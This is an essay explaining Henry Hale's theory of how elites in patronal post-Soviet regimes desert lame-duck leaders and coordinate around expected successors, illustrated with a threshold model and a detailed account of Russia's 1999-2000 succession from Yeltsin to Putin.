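# Lame-duck leaders and elite coordination around expected successors in patronal regimes, and whether expectations of AI dominance could work the same way

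## Why elites in patronal regimes follow the leader they expect next

A lame duck is a leader whom people widely expect to leave power and who therefore loses the ability to reward and punish before actually leaving. In the United States, the term usually describes a president near the end of a final term. In former Soviet countries, the condition has often been more serious. Governors and businessmen who helped a president win one election have backed the opposition in the next, and between 2003 and 2005 the presidents of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan all lost control over who would succeed them.

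Henry Hale, a political scientist at George Washington University, has been working on an explanation since at least 2005. In his account, elites in patronal regimes try above all to be on the side of whoever will hold power next. They back the president as long as they expect him to stay, but once they expect him to go, they start moving to somebody else before anyone has voted.

### Patronalism and the need for a protector

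Hale (2017), in *Russian Patronal Politics Beyond Putin*, defines patronalism as a social equilibrium in which people arrange their political and economic lives "primarily around the personalized exchange of concrete rewards and punishments". In the opposite kind of politics, people act together because they share an ideology, or because they belong to a class or nation most of whose members they will never meet. Personal connections matter in every society, but in a highly patronal one they usually prevail when they conflict with a law or a conviction.

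An equilibrium here is a pattern that persists because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Hale's example is a mayor who refuses to pay bribes, build up favours with her superiors or pressure anyone. A company that might have built a factory in her town builds it in another, where the mayor is willing to do these things. Her constituents may be furious about corruption in general and still conclude that she is bad at her job. The same reasoning makes it sensible for an official to appoint a cousin as deputy, since where everybody cheats, a cousin is less likely to cheat the official.

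In *Patronal Politics and the Great Power of Expectations*, Hale (2014) describes the result as a vicious cycle. People who do not expect others to follow formal rules will not risk a joint venture without a side payment, a close personal bond or a guarantee backed by force. People who do not expect the government to act impartially press their own patrons to take what they can from it before other patrons do. Hale adds that much of this behavior has its own morality. An official who never looks after his own people can seem callous to them, and a developer who will not pay the right officials may never build the housing the town needs.

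Hale finds patron-client politics in Russia, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia centuries before 1917, so he does not think communism created it. He regards it as the normal condition of human societies and the modern West as a late and partial exception. He also distinguishes patronalism from dictatorship, counting India and Romania as patronal democracies and noting that Nazi Germany did not run on patronal lines. Hale (2016), in *25 Years After the USSR*, gives a more direct reason for looking beyond individual rulers. Eduard Shevardnadze of Georgia had been Gorbachev's foreign minister, Levon Ter-Petrossian of Armenia had been a dissident, and Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan was an academic from outside the party apparatus. Observers at first took all three for democrats, but all three came to use authoritarian methods. The comparison makes it hard to blame personal character, though by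 itself it would also fit other explanations, such as the temptation a strong presidency creates for anyone who holds it.

The main actors in a patronal system are networks of people who are linked by personal acquaintance and act together in politics. The links can come from family, marriage, godparentage, a shared school or neighbourhood, or years of working together. These bonds can be warm and long-lasting, and need not involve an exchange of favours. Hale distinguishes three sorts of powerful network in Russia: those of the oligarchs, which grew out of business; regional political machines, usually under a governor; and networks that grew out of the state apparatus. The strongest have people in the bureaucracy, companies, the media and several parties at once, so party and ministry affiliations are a poor guide to who is allied with whom. Networks that began in the same organisation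 can also be enemies, as in Russia, where former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, have fought each other bitterly.

Networks therefore have an urgent reason to care who rules. A firm in a country with dependable courts can back a losing candidate and go on trading, but a network that cannot rely on courts may lose its assets when its enemies take office. It needs personal access to the leader, or at least must avoid having offended the winner. *Interpreting the Color Revolutions and Prospects for Post-Soviet Democratization* (Hale 2005), a policy memo written just after the three upheavals of 2003 to 2005, lists what a president could do to people with something to lose. He could revoke a business's licence, have its owner prosecuted for tax evasion, use a corrupt court to strike a politician from the ballot, or cut off central funding to a disobedient region. He could also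 buy support with cash from accounts outside the official budget, and use compromising material from the security services against those unwilling to sell it.

Governors and magnates could in theory band together and remove a president who held such powers. They seldom do while he is secure, because they want different things and he can play them off against each other.

### Single and competing pyramids

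Large networks all have to choose sides at about the same time, and each choice changes the odds for the rest. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. Ten governors may all privately prefer a challenger, but if each expects the other nine to stay with the president, each has good reason to stay too, and the president keeps their support.

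*Constitutions, Elections, and Regime Dynamics* (2014), the fourth chapter of Hale's 2015 book, concludes that power in a patronal society is a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. A coalition can pay its members and frighten its enemies only if enough people join it, and people join the coalition they expect others to join. A politician can therefore become strong because elites believe he will be strong, whatever the source of that belief, and he can become weak in the same way. Money and police still matter in this account, but much of the money belongs to networks that can take it elsewhere, and police officers consider their own careers when deciding whom to obey.

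Hale calls a regime a single-pyramid system when its main networks have settled on one chief patron, usually the president. Networks outside the pyramid end up marginal or broken. Opposition parties may remain legal, but they struggle to raise money, get on television or even rent a hall, because nobody with a business to protect wants to annoy the chief patron. Often no one has to order people to refuse them. Rivalry continues inside the pyramid, where networks compete for the president's favour and his relatives and old friends try to push aside allies who joined later. Managing this rivalry takes a lot of a president's time. A clumsy move against one network can alarm several others, and Hale thinks this is one reason post-Soviet rulers have tended to tighten control slowly.

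In a competing-pyramid system, two or more coalitions of roughly equal strength oppose each other. Each has its own money and often its own television channels, and each willingly shelters its rivals' critics, so journalists and opposition politicians can work more freely. This freedom comes from the balance of power, and corruption remains heavy on all sides. Hale's clearest case is Ukraine from 2005 to 2010, when the networks of Viktor Yushchenko, Viktor Yanukovych and Yulia Tymoshenko kept one another in check. In that period, Ukraine was the only post-Soviet state outside the Baltics that Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights, rated "Free".

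The two labels describe how networks are arranged. A country can move from one arrangement to the other without any change in its laws or its politicians' habits. Hale argues that much of what outsiders have taken for democratisation, and later for its failure, was this kind of shift.

### How an incumbent loses his allies

Elites begin to shift their support when they expect the chief patron to leave. He may have said that he will respect a constitutional term limit, he may be visibly ill, or a scandal may have made another candidacy hard to imagine. This expectation does him little harm unless it is widespread, because a network that suspects he is finished but thinks the others disagree is still wise to keep supporting him. Hale observed in 2005 that the presidents of Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had so far escaped this problem because they had got round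 their term limits and stayed in good health, and few people expected any of them to leave soon.

Once elites expect a president to leave office soon, his threats and promises start to lose their force. He still commands the same police and tax office, but he has less time to use them. A magnate who defects today fears what may happen to his company over the next several years, and for most of those years someone else will be in charge. A promise of a contract or a governorship loses value for the same reason. The subordinates who would have to carry out a threat also know this, and may be slow to make enemies in the camp that looks likely to win.

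A president can try to transfer his supporters' loyalty by naming an heir, and this sometimes works. In Hale's analysis, the difficulty is that the supporters are rival networks that tolerated each other because the president stood above them, and the heir can come from only one of them. The others have to worry about what he will do once in office. He could shut them out of government, take their assets, force them abroad or jail them, even if they had supported him in the election. The old president's assurances offer little protection because he will not be there to enforce them, and the heir cannot easily commit himself to treating them well. A network also has something to gain by leaving the heir's camp, because if it wins, it will control the presidency and everything the presidency can hand out.

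So rivals begin to bid for support. Coalitions form around a second candidate and sometimes a third, governors deliver or withhold votes, and television stations that had all praised the same man start to attack each other's candidates. Elites who spent years keeping people out of politics now also want voters and crowds on their side, so they allow rallies and critical news programmes that would have been impossible a year earlier. These changes make the country look much more democratic, and in some respects it is more democratic.

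Once enough networks agree on who will win, elites stop dividing and start to unite behind him. *After Revolution* (Hale 2014) explains why the political opening rarely lasts, even when the winner came to power in a free vote with a crowd behind him. Networks that opposed him now need his goodwill, and he has just shown his strength in public. Even a new president who is only first among equals in his coalition gains, because elites who are unsure whom to back tend to back the man in office. He can speed this up by punishing some elites and rewarding others, or simply by overlooking his friends' corruption and ignoring everyone else's requests. Moving too fast may provoke his remaining rivals into combining against him. If he is patient, a single pyramid forms again and holds until elites start to expect him to leave.

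Hale calls this alternation a regime cycle. By his count, the average Freedom House score for political rights in the twelve post-Soviet states outside the Baltic changed direction at least eleven times between 1991 and 2015, while the net loss of freedom since 1992 was less than one point on a seven-point scale. Under Gorbachev, the same territory had gained three points in about four years. These figures fit movement back and forth better than a steady decline into dictatorship. They cannot show that successions caused the movement, and an average over twelve countries hides much of what happens in any one of them, since a one-point change in one country shifts it by only 0.08. Evidence for the mechanism has to come from the timing of events within individual countries.

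A fair test of the theory needs evidence of what elites expected, and when, that is separate from their desertion of the president. If desertion is the only evidence that they expected him to leave, every desertion will count as proof of the expectation that is supposed to explain it, and the theory cannot be proved wrong. Separate evidence could include the date a term ended, a public statement, a known illness, or a poll. Post-Soviet constitutions help because most of them put the date of the next presidential election in writing.

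### The presidency as a focal point, and the separate role of popularity

People who need to coordinate but cannot simply agree tend to look for something that stands out and that each can expect the others to notice too. Game theorists call this a focal point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main railway station. Hale argues that the presidency is the focal point for the networks of a patronal country.

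A presidentialist constitution concentrates executive power in a single directly elected president. *Formal Constitutions in Informal Politics* (2011) distinguishes two effects that such a constitution has on expectations. The first is an information effect. Only one network can hold the presidency at a time, and holding it is evidence of strength, because a weak network would probably not have gained it. The second is a focal effect. Even elites who doubt the president's strength can guess that others will gather round the office, which gives them reason to do so themselves. Neither effect requires anyone to obey the constitution. Networks can use it to decide whom to follow while ignoring most of its clauses, and much of what they then coordinate on is illegal.

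Hale argues that a constitution can matter a great deal even in a lawless country, because it shapes what people expect. This is an unusual position in an old debate. Many scholars have held either that constitutions shape politics because politicians follow them, or that they make no difference where the rule of law is weak.

The presidency unites elite networks but also sets the date when they are likely to split. A fixed election date, and even more a term limit, lets all elites know at the same time when the question of the next patron will arise. Elections do not have this effect in a full dictatorship, where no opponent can stand. Hale (2014), in *Nonrevolution in Post-Soviet Presidential Systems*, expects such regimes to have either irregular cycles or very long ones that follow the dictator's age, and he does not regard them as immune to these splits.

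Other constitutions should work differently. Where a president and a prime minister each hold real power, networks have two prominent offices to rally around and may split between them. A parliamentarist constitution places the top executive posts under parliament. *Patronal Politics* (2014) says this affects how far executive power can be divided and how many separate bodies formally choose who holds it. Hale's 2005 memo gave a practical reason why a weaker presidency might reduce conflict. If a network that loses the presidency keeps some share of government, or at least faces a president with fewer means to ruin it, then losing is less dangerous, and so is open opposition between elections. Broader comparisons among countries are needed to judge how well the record supports this.

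In the theory, popularity matters independently of holding office. A network with a popular leader can bring more voters to the polls, and more committed protesters into the streets if the count is disputed. Other networks know this and prefer to side with it. Popularity therefore helps a sitting president hold his pyramid together and helps an outgoing one pass it on. If much of the electorate will vote for whomever he endorses, his rivals do better to seek his endorsement than to fight him.

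This yields a more exact prediction than the lame-duck idea alone. An expected departure should lead to quarrels among elites, but the ruling network should fall only if it is also unpopular. Hale reports that both conditions were present in every case in which a dominant presidential network in a post-Soviet country lost power after building a single pyramid. Where a departing leader or his chosen heir was popular, there were often tensions and sometimes an open fight, but the incumbents won. However, the pattern comes from a small number of countries, and Hale knew how each case ended when he judged which presidents had been lame ducks.

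A sceptic might answer that popularity is only another product of control, since a president who owns the television stations can expect good ratings. Hale accepts that closed media sustain popularity but denies that they create it. He says that Vladimir Putin in Russia, Alyaksandr Lukashenka in Belarus, Nursultan Nazarbayev in Kazakhstan and Heydar Aliyev in Azerbaijan were largely popular before they built their political machines and media monopolies. This reply is reasonable for the early years of those presidencies but weaker twenty years later, when nobody has heard a rival speak on national television and a pollster's question may seem like a test of loyalty.

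### An illustration with ten networks

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can turn. Suppose ten networks of equal weight must decide whether to back the heir an outgoing president has named. Each will back him only if it expects at least a certain share of the ten to do the same. The thresholds are 20, 30, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80 and 80 per cent.

If everyone expects the heir to have 75 per cent support, the eight networks with thresholds of 75 or less back him. Everyone then sees 80 per cent support, which is enough for the last two networks, so all ten back him. If everyone expects 74 per cent, the two networks that need 75 stay away and only six back him. Support of 60 per cent is enough for only the three networks with thresholds of 20, 30 and 60, so support falls to 30 per cent. That is enough for two networks, and their 20 per cent is enough for only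 one. That last network needs 20 per cent, so it leaves when support falls to 10, and no one backs the heir.

| Round | Networks backing the heir if all first expect 75 per cent | Networks backing the heir if all first expect 74 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

Each network has the same wealth, tastes and opinion of the heir in both columns. The expected level of support differs by only one percentage point, yet one column ends in unanimous support and the other in none. Let F(x) be the share of networks whose threshold is x or lower. If networks expect a share x to back the heir, F(x) of them will do so, and F(x) becomes the next expectation. Support stops changing only where F(x) equals x, and with these ten thresholds that happens at zero and 100 per cent and nowhere in between.

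The slide can start even if only one network lowers its expectation. Suppose nine networks expect 75 per cent support for the heir, but the tenth, one of the two that require 75, expects only 74. Seven back the heir in the first round. That 70 per cent is too low for the other network that requires 75, so it drops out, leaving six, and the slide continues as before.

The example can represent an heir's popularity by lowering each network's threshold, since backing a popular heir is less risky. If every threshold falls by ten points, an expectation of 74 per cent, which previously left the heir with no backers, brings in all ten networks at once. An expectation of 64 per cent now splits the networks. Six back the heir, which is just enough support to keep those six, and the other four stay out. If the four can agree on a candidate of their own, the country has two competing pyramids.

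This kind of reasoning is older than Hale's theory. Timur Kuran's study of the East European revolutions of 1989, which Hale cites, explains that they surprised almost everyone because people hid what they thought until enough others had shown themselves. Private information of this kind is the largest thing missing from the ten-network example, where all the networks share one expectation and can see the true count after each round. Among real elites, one governor may have heard from a doctor that the president is dying while another has heard that he is recovering, and neither knows what the other has heard. This is a good part of why public events matter so much in successions. A well-connected magnate may learn nothing new about the president from an election result or a feeble appearance on television, but he does learn that everybody else now knows what he knew.

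Real networks can also hedge in secret. A businessman can attend the heir's rally and send money to the challenger the same evening, so the heir's visible support is overstated and can collapse faster than declared loyalties would suggest. The example gives all ten networks equal weight, whereas the choices of the biggest ones influence all the others. It keeps the thresholds fixed, though an outgoing president will spend heavily to lower them and a rival to raise them. Its networks react only to the previous round, but one that foresaw the whole slide would leave at the start. It also leaves out voters. With so much missing, nobody could calculate a real country's tipping point in advance, so the theory explains why elites desert suddenly better than it predicts when they will.

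### From the 2005 article to the 2015 book

Hale first set out the argument in 2005, in a journal article and in the policy memo of that December. He offered the article's country histories more as illustrations than as a test. His central concept then was patronal presidentialism, meaning a directly elected presidency with great formal powers and even greater informal ones. In the memo, he argued that the revolutions in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan were one phase of a cycle rather than the democratic breakthroughs they were commonly thought to be, and he expected politics in such countries to become less open again. He thought Ukraine was the most likely exception because the settlement there was due to transfer some of the president's powers to parliament.

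That was a forecast, which is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to events afterwards. It did fairly well at first. Hale notes in *Patronal Politics* that by 2007 Freedom House rated both Georgia and Kyrgyzstan as less democratic than in the year before their revolutions, while Ukraine kept its better ratings until 2010. However, the forecast covered only three countries, and Georgia and Kyrgyzstan already showed signs of closing again when Hale made it, since both new presidents had won their first elections with nearly 90 per cent of the vote.

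Hale's 2011 article made the argument about constitutions more precise. He introduced information and focal effects and the contrast between single and competing pyramids, and applied them to both presidential constitutions and those that divide executive power. He then traced events in Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan from 2005 to 2010 to explain why one country's revolution had led to a real if brief democratic opening and the other's had not.

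Hale's 2015 book reversed the theory by making patronalism, the social equilibrium, its foundation and treating the presidency as one of several things that can affect how networks coordinate within it. This let him include parliamentary systems and full dictatorships, and gave popular support a larger role than it had in the memo. He drew on thirty-five cases: the fifteen former Soviet republics, four breakaway territories that few states recognise, fifteen other formerly communist countries in Europe, and Mongolia. Hale also criticises the habit of grading each country every year and then trying to explain the grade. If regimes move in cycles, the same regime will look like two different kinds when it is graded once while a president is secure and again while he is leaving.

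Hale's later essays mostly apply this framework. In his introduction to Magyar's *Stubborn Structures* (2019), he also describes a problem that affects all the evidence. He writes that informal deals are hard to study because nobody records them in official texts, because many are illegal and the parties hide them, and because they keep changing. Elites' expectations are even harder to observe than their deals. Historians of a succession can usually establish when a president's term was due to end, what he said about it, how he stood in the polls and which governors backed whom, but they mostly have to infer what those governors believed about each other at the time.

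## Russia, 1998 to 2000: elites back one successor, then another

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, won re-election in 1996 with little to rely on except his office. A few months before the vote, his support was in single digits and bettors favoured Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist leader. *Defective Democracy*, a history of Russian electoral law in the 1990s, reports that Yeltsin meant to cancel the election, dissolve parliament and ban opposition parties. Hale credits Anatoly Chubais, who had run the privatisation programme, with persuading him to compete instead. Yeltsin then built a coalition of state officials, most of the oligarchs and several regional machines. The oligarchs slanted news coverage in his favour, and the unusually powerful leaders of the republics of Tatarstan and Bashkortostan delivered votes.

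Hale's *The Origins of United Russia and the Putin Presidency* describes how Yeltsin's team also channelled money to Aleksandr Lebed, a retired general, so that he would take nationalist votes from Zyuganov. Lebed came third with 15 per cent and endorsed Yeltsin, who won the runoff. Three years later many of the governors who had helped Yeltsin were working for his opponents, although his constitutional powers had not changed.

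### Yeltsin becomes a lame duck

The constitution barred Yeltsin from another term, and he made clear that he would respect it. Everyone also knew when the election to replace him was due. Before the voting began, PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, listed a parliamentary election for 19 December 1999 and a presidential one for 9 July 2000. Yeltsin's health also suggested that his time in power was ending. During his long spells of illness, heavy drinking and depression, a handful of insiders effectively ran the country.

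Yeltsin was also very unpopular. In January 1998, 19 per cent of Russians thought the country was moving in the right direction, according to tables from the Levada Center (2020), an independent Russian polling organisation. By February 1999, after the financial crash of the previous August, only 7 per cent thought so and 78 per cent thought the country was on the wrong path. The term limit, the illness and the polls were all public before the largest group of governors deserted him in August 1999. They are therefore evidence, independent of the desertion itself, that elites expected him to leave.

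### Governors and magnates gather around Primakov

Yury Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow, was the first politician to organise for the succession. Early in 1998 Yeltsin dismissed his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose party, Our Home Is Russia, had brought together many regional leaders. Luzhkov set out to build an opposition party, Fatherland, from what was left of Chernomyrdin's party.

Luzhkov had a lot to offer allies. Sistema, a business group founded by the city, acquired more than a hundred companies during the 1990s, and its banks survived the 1998 crash in good condition because they had stayed out of government bonds. Poorer regions depended on Moscow's banks, so Luzhkov could do favours for their governors. He launched his own television network, TV Center, in 1997. Vladimir Gusinsky was also an ally, and his Most Group owned NTV, the channel with the country's most influential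 news analysis. NTV popularised the name "the Family" for Yeltsin's inner circle, which made them sound like a mafia clan.

Most governors still kept their distance. The wealth that made Luzhkov useful also made him their main rival for revenue and investment, and they did not want him as a leader. Yevgeny Primakov's arrival changed their minds. He had been prime minister while the economy began to recover from the crash, until Yeltsin dismissed him in May 1999. He had a reputation for honesty, and many observers considered him the most popular politician in Russia. On 17 August he joined Luzhkov, and so did All Russia, an alliance of powerful governors that included Mintimer Shaimiev of Tatarstan and Murtaza Rakhimov of Bashkortostan. The new bloc was called Fatherland–All Russia.

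Shaimiev and Rakhimov are the clearest examples of governors who changed sides. Their political machines had helped Yeltsin win in 1996, but the two governors now joined men who were calling for the prosecution of his associates. They went to Primakov even though Yeltsin had named his heir, a little-known official called Vladimir Putin, eight days earlier.

Other politicians also expected Primakov to win. Communist leaders hinted that they might support him for president if he did well in the parliamentary election and promised parliament more power. Most commentators predicted that his bloc would win outright, some people speculated that it would get 65 per cent of the vote, and a few worried that Russia was about to become a one-party state. Hale later said at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that Primakov had seemed the most likely winner until Putin's sudden rise.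 The governors who joined Primakov made a sensible choice given what they knew in August.

Russia now had what Hale calls a competing-pyramid system. Smyth (2002) lists Fatherland–All Russia among the country's "parties of power", alongside three blocs that began in the Kremlin, but traces its origin to regional powers.

### Yeltsin's circle looks for an heir

Luzhkov saw that it was dangerous to make the people around Yeltsin desperate. In June 1999 he proposed giving retired presidents lifetime seats in the upper house of parliament, where they would have immunity from prosecution. The offer would have protected Yeltsin but not the network under him, which included his daughter Tatyana Dyachenko, the oil magnate Roman Abramovich, the businessman Boris Berezovsky and the head of the presidential administration, Aleksandr Voloshin. They owed their wealth or power largely to Yeltsin and could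 expect criminal investigations if Primakov won, so they had every reason to fight on even if Yeltsin could retire safely.

They first proposed several rival blocs for governors, but these failed. Sergei Stepashin, who replaced Primakov as prime minister, also tried to form a governors' bloc and says that the Kremlin undermined him. Yeltsin wrote in his memoirs that he had always thought Stepashin too soft for the presidency. On 9 August Yeltsin dismissed Stepashin, appointed Putin to replace him and told the country that Putin should be its next president.

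Putin was then head of the FSB, the domestic successor to the KGB, and had earlier managed the Kremlin's relations with the regions. While Primakov was prime minister and Berezovsky was under criminal investigation, Putin came to a birthday party for Berezovsky's wife when most senior officials stayed away. Berezovsky later cited this as a reason for trusting Putin. He took it as a sign that Putin put loyalty ahead of public opinion, a reason that fits patronal politics well.

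Yeltsin's naming Putin as his heir did not make Putin the expected successor. In August 2 per cent of Russians said they would vote for Putin, whom pollsters had not previously included in their lists. Most observers thought Yeltsin's endorsement would ruin his chances. As late as 13 October Igor Shabdurasulov, the deputy head of Yeltsin's own administration, said publicly that the administration was not ready to back Putin or anyone else.

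### The bombings and the war in Chechnya

In early August Chechen warlords had invaded Dagestan, a neighbouring Russian region. On 9 and 13 September bombs destroyed two apartment buildings in Moscow. These bombings and two more explosions in smaller cities killed more than 300 people. In the Wilson Center's *A Pollster's Perspective on the Putin Phenomenon*, the pollster Aleksandr Oslon recalls that the attacks made tens of millions of people afraid in their own homes at the same time, and that no other event of the 1990s had come close to doing so. Putin blamed Chechnya and sent in the army.

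Who planted the bombs remains in dispute. Berezovsky, after he had fallen out with Putin, promoted the theory that the FSB planted them to make Putin president, while officials have accused Berezovsky of financing Chechen separatists. Hale finds too little evidence to settle the matter. He also asks why the FSB would have chosen Putin over Primakov, who was senior to him and reputedly also had a KGB past. The invasion, at least, was not devised to help Putin. Stepashin says that he, Putin and other officials began planning a more limited operation in March 1999, after kidnappers seized a Russian general.

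Putin's approval rating rose from 31 per cent in August to 80 per cent in November, according to *How Authentic is Putin's Approval Rating?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2015) by Denis Volkov, a sociologist at the Levada Center. Volkov attributes the rise to the bombings, the war and the beginning of economic recovery. The Moscow Times (2020) gives Levada's September figure as 53 per cent. The table shows these ratings alongside the main events and how Unity, the bloc that Yeltsin's circle created that autumn, fared.

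| Month | Main events | Polls and votes, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | Yeltsin appoints Putin; Fatherland–All Russia forms | 31 approve of Putin; 2 would vote for him |
| September | Bombings in Moscow; Unity forms | 53 approve of Putin |
| October | Unity holds its founding congress | Unity at about 5 |
| November | Putin endorses Unity | 80 approve of Putin; Unity rises from 9 to 18 |
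| December | Parliamentary election; Yeltsin resigns | 51 would vote for Putin; Unity wins 23 |
| January 2000 | Putin campaigns as acting president | 79 approve of Putin |
| March | Presidential election | Putin wins about 53 |

In January 2000, when 79 per cent of Russians approved of Putin, 56 per cent still said that Russia was on the wrong path, according to the Levada Center's tables. Russians were not especially attached to the war either. In September 1999, 53 per cent said they would be happy to see Chechnya leave Russia. In late November, 48 per cent would have supported a halt to the fighting if Putin had proposed one, and 42 per cent would have opposed it. Hale concludes that voters wanted somebody to act decisively and cared less about what he did.

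### Television takes sides

The Kremlin also used ORT, a state-controlled television channel. In the autumn ORT scheduled a programme by Sergei Dorenko in the same slot as *Itogi*, NTV's Sunday evening news analysis programme. Few people expected Dorenko to compete successfully, because *Itogi* had a devoted audience and had been exposing corruption in Yeltsin's circle for months.

Dorenko attacked Luzhkov every week. Some of his charges, such as corruption in the Moscow bureaucracy, were plausible, but he also made implausible ones, linking the mayor to the murder of an American businessman and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect. The attacks on Primakov came later and were mostly about his age, though one ORT report claimed that he was terminally ill. RTR, the other state channel, joined the attacks, while NTV and TV Center supported Fatherland–All Russia. Rakhimov took Dorenko's programme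 off the air in Bashkortostan.

The strategy was to disgrace Luzhkov first, so that Primakov would be damaged by association. In Hale's analysis, its deeper purpose was to destroy the focal point that had let the governors unite, which was the expectation that Primakov would win. They had never liked Luzhkov much and had little else in common.

Dorenko's attacks seem to have worked. He beat *Itogi* in the ratings, and in one survey 34 per cent of respondents called his programme the most trustworthy of its kind, against 23 per cent for *Itogi*. One Sunday Primakov telephoned *Itogi* to complain on air about what Dorenko had just said, which revealed to viewers that he had been watching Dorenko's programme. Surveys by Timothy Colton and Michael McFaul found that Fatherland–All Russia won 5.6 per cent of the vote among people who fully trusted Dorenko and 29.8 per cent among those who completely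 mistrusted him. The gap probably exaggerates his influence, since people who already disliked Luzhkov had more reason to believe what Dorenko said about him.

### Governors hedge with Unity

Unity also began as a decoy. Aleksei Golovkov, who had persuaded the Kremlin to finance Lebed in 1996, ran its campaign, and Berezovsky did much of the planning. They wanted to give governors an alternative to Fatherland–All Russia, so that it would do badly in the parliamentary election and Primakov would look weaker as a presidential candidate. Few of its planners expected Unity to win many seats. Of the earlier Kremlin parties, Russia's Choice had won 16 per cent in 1993 and Our Home Is Russia only 10 per cent in 1995.

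By early October thirty-nine governors had signed a letter of support. At its founding congress on 3 October, Unity announced a council that included Aleksandr Rutskoi of Kursk, Yevgeny Nazdratenko of the Primorye region on the Pacific and Vladimir Platov of Tver. The governors had risked very little in this apparent mass movement towards the Kremlin. Only Platov joined the party's list of candidates, and only Kursk contributed a significant number of officials from its regional administration. The rest sent minor functionaries from districts and villages, which let them claim credit with the Kremlin and still tell Primakov, if he won, that they had sent nobody important.

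Sergei Shoigu, the emergencies minister and Unity's leader, spent the autumn trying to win over regional leaders from the rival bloc. He visited Tatarstan, Bashkortostan, Ingushetia and St Petersburg, and gave Tatarstan's president, Shaimiev, an award from the emergencies ministry. For most of the campaign he had only modest success.

Putin also hedged. He kept away from Unity in October and early November because it was polling close to the 5 per cent needed to enter parliament, and his advisers feared that a failed party would damage him. By mid-November they had decided that Unity would survive and that many governors would follow Putin if he backed it. In late November he said on television that, as a private citizen, he would vote for Unity. Its support rose from 9 to 18 per cent within about a week.

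### The parliamentary election as a signal

Under the 1993 constitution the Duma, the lower house of parliament, had little power over the government. Elites fought over the 1999 Duma election because its results would help them judge the presidential race. A commentary in The Japan Times (1999) on 5 September, more than three months before the vote, described the Duma election as in a sense a primary for the presidential one. The political scientist Olga Shvetsova later called it an elite presidential "primary" in the title of a chapter on the election. Myagkov and Ordeshook, in *The Trail of Votes in Russia's 1999 Duma and 2000 Presidential Elections*, likewise describe Russian parties of the time as vehicles for Moscow politicians with presidential ambitions.

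The Duma election can be compared to an American primary, in which a party's supporters vote on several contenders and those who do badly drop out. Russian elites had no such procedure, but the Duma election measured each side's strength on a date everyone knew in advance, and its public result came early enough for them to change sides before the presidential vote.

Polls had shown since November that Putin was popular, but a network choosing a protector also needed to know whether he could turn his ratings into votes in an actual election, with governors pressing voters and officials counting the ballots. Hale argues that the vote settled this by showing that he could.

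On 19 December the Communists won about 24 per cent of the party-list vote, Unity 23 and Fatherland–All Russia 13. Yeltsin admitted in his memoirs that nobody had expected such a result for Unity. By past standards 13 per cent was quite good for a centrist party outside the Kremlin's control, but it was a catastrophe for Fatherland–All Russia because everyone had expected much more in August, and that expectation was why the governors had joined. Luzhkov had given up his presidential hopes in the autumn, and Primakov gave up his after the vote.

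Yeltsin resigned on 31 December, which made Putin acting president and brought the presidential election forward from July to 26 March. Elites now had an incumbent to rally around instead of a lame duck, and any new challenger had less than three months to organise. A note McFaul added to *Russia's 1999 Parliamentary Elections* after the resignation already referred to the "apparent inevitability" of Putin's victory. The resignation came only twelve days after the Duma vote, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to that impression, but Primakov's bloc could no longer claim to be the winning side even before Yeltsin left.

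By March, Fatherland–All Russia was itself supporting Putin. He won in the first round with about 53 per cent, while Zyuganov took about 29. Hale's account gives dates for the alliances but not for when each governor abandoned Primakov, so it cannot show whether Shaimiev and Rakhimov helped cause the collapse or only accepted it afterwards.

### Putin's popularity and the Kremlin's resources

*Prezidentskie vybory-2000*, by the Russian sociologist Rutkevich (2000), mostly credits a carefully calculated manoeuvre by Yeltsin and his closest associates. They had the means to carry one out, since they controlled two national television channels, could raise money through ministries and friendly companies, and could replace a prime minister whenever they liked.

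Those means had not been enough before. The Kremlin parties of 1993 and 1995 had much the same backing and did poorly, and the blocs the Kremlin offered to governors in the summer of 1999 failed. In October, Unity had state television, Berezovsky's money and thirty-nine governors' signatures, yet its support was still about 5 per cent. Its biggest jump came when Putin, the most popular man in the country, endorsed it. Propaganda alone does not easily explain Putin's own rise either, because Russians did not believe much of what they heard about the war. In January 2000 only 14 per cent expected it to end in victory by the end of March, and in February 27 per cent said they believed Putin's statements about it.

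But Putin gained this popularity through his office, since he could respond to the bombings by ordering an invasion only because Yeltsin had made him prime minister a month earlier. The rise in Putin's ratings also does not by itself explain why Primakov's bloc fell so far. The television campaign probably mattered more to that fall, although the two effects are difficult to separate because Dorenko's attacks and the war began within weeks of each other. The Kremlin's resources probably did most of the damage to Luzhkov and Primakov, while Putin's popularity gave governors and businessmen another candidate to back.

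Fatherland–All Russia also made serious mistakes. It had two television networks, several newspapers and a rich city behind it, but its leaders were so sure of winning that they had no plan for a counterattack. Luzhkov deported hundreds of people from Moscow in a campaign aimed at Chechens, while Primakov opposed such deportations, so the bloc had no clear position on the issue that voters cared about most. The bloc never linked Putin to Yeltsin's unpopular friends. In October, Primakov told an interviewer who asked about the war not to make him criticise the government. Hale thinks a more aggressive campaign could have stopped Putin early.

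Russia only partly fits a simple version of the theory. As Hale would expect, the coalition of an unpopular, departing president split, but his network kept the presidency because it found a popular heir in time. The elites' wish to be on the winning side explains why they gathered so quickly around Primakov and then accepted Putin, but not why Putin won, which depended on terrorist attacks that no governor could have foreseen in August.

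### What happened to the networks that chose wrongly

Gusinsky and Luzhkov were both on the losing side, but Hale writes that Putin eliminated Gusinsky's network and co-opted Luzhkov's. Luzhkov remained mayor for years. Volkov notes that he stayed popular in Moscow until he lost the post, and that his high ratings then disappeared within weeks. Putin probably treated the two networks differently because Luzhkov's city machine could deliver votes to whoever was in the Kremlin, while Gusinsky's hostile television channel could help the next challenger.

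Some people changed sides successfully. Sergei Yastrzhembsky, who had run Luzhkov's public relations during the campaign, became Putin's chief spokesman on the Chechen war soon after the election. Luzhkov blamed him for losing the argument in the media, and some suspected that the Kremlin had bought him, though former members of Luzhkov's camp denied it.

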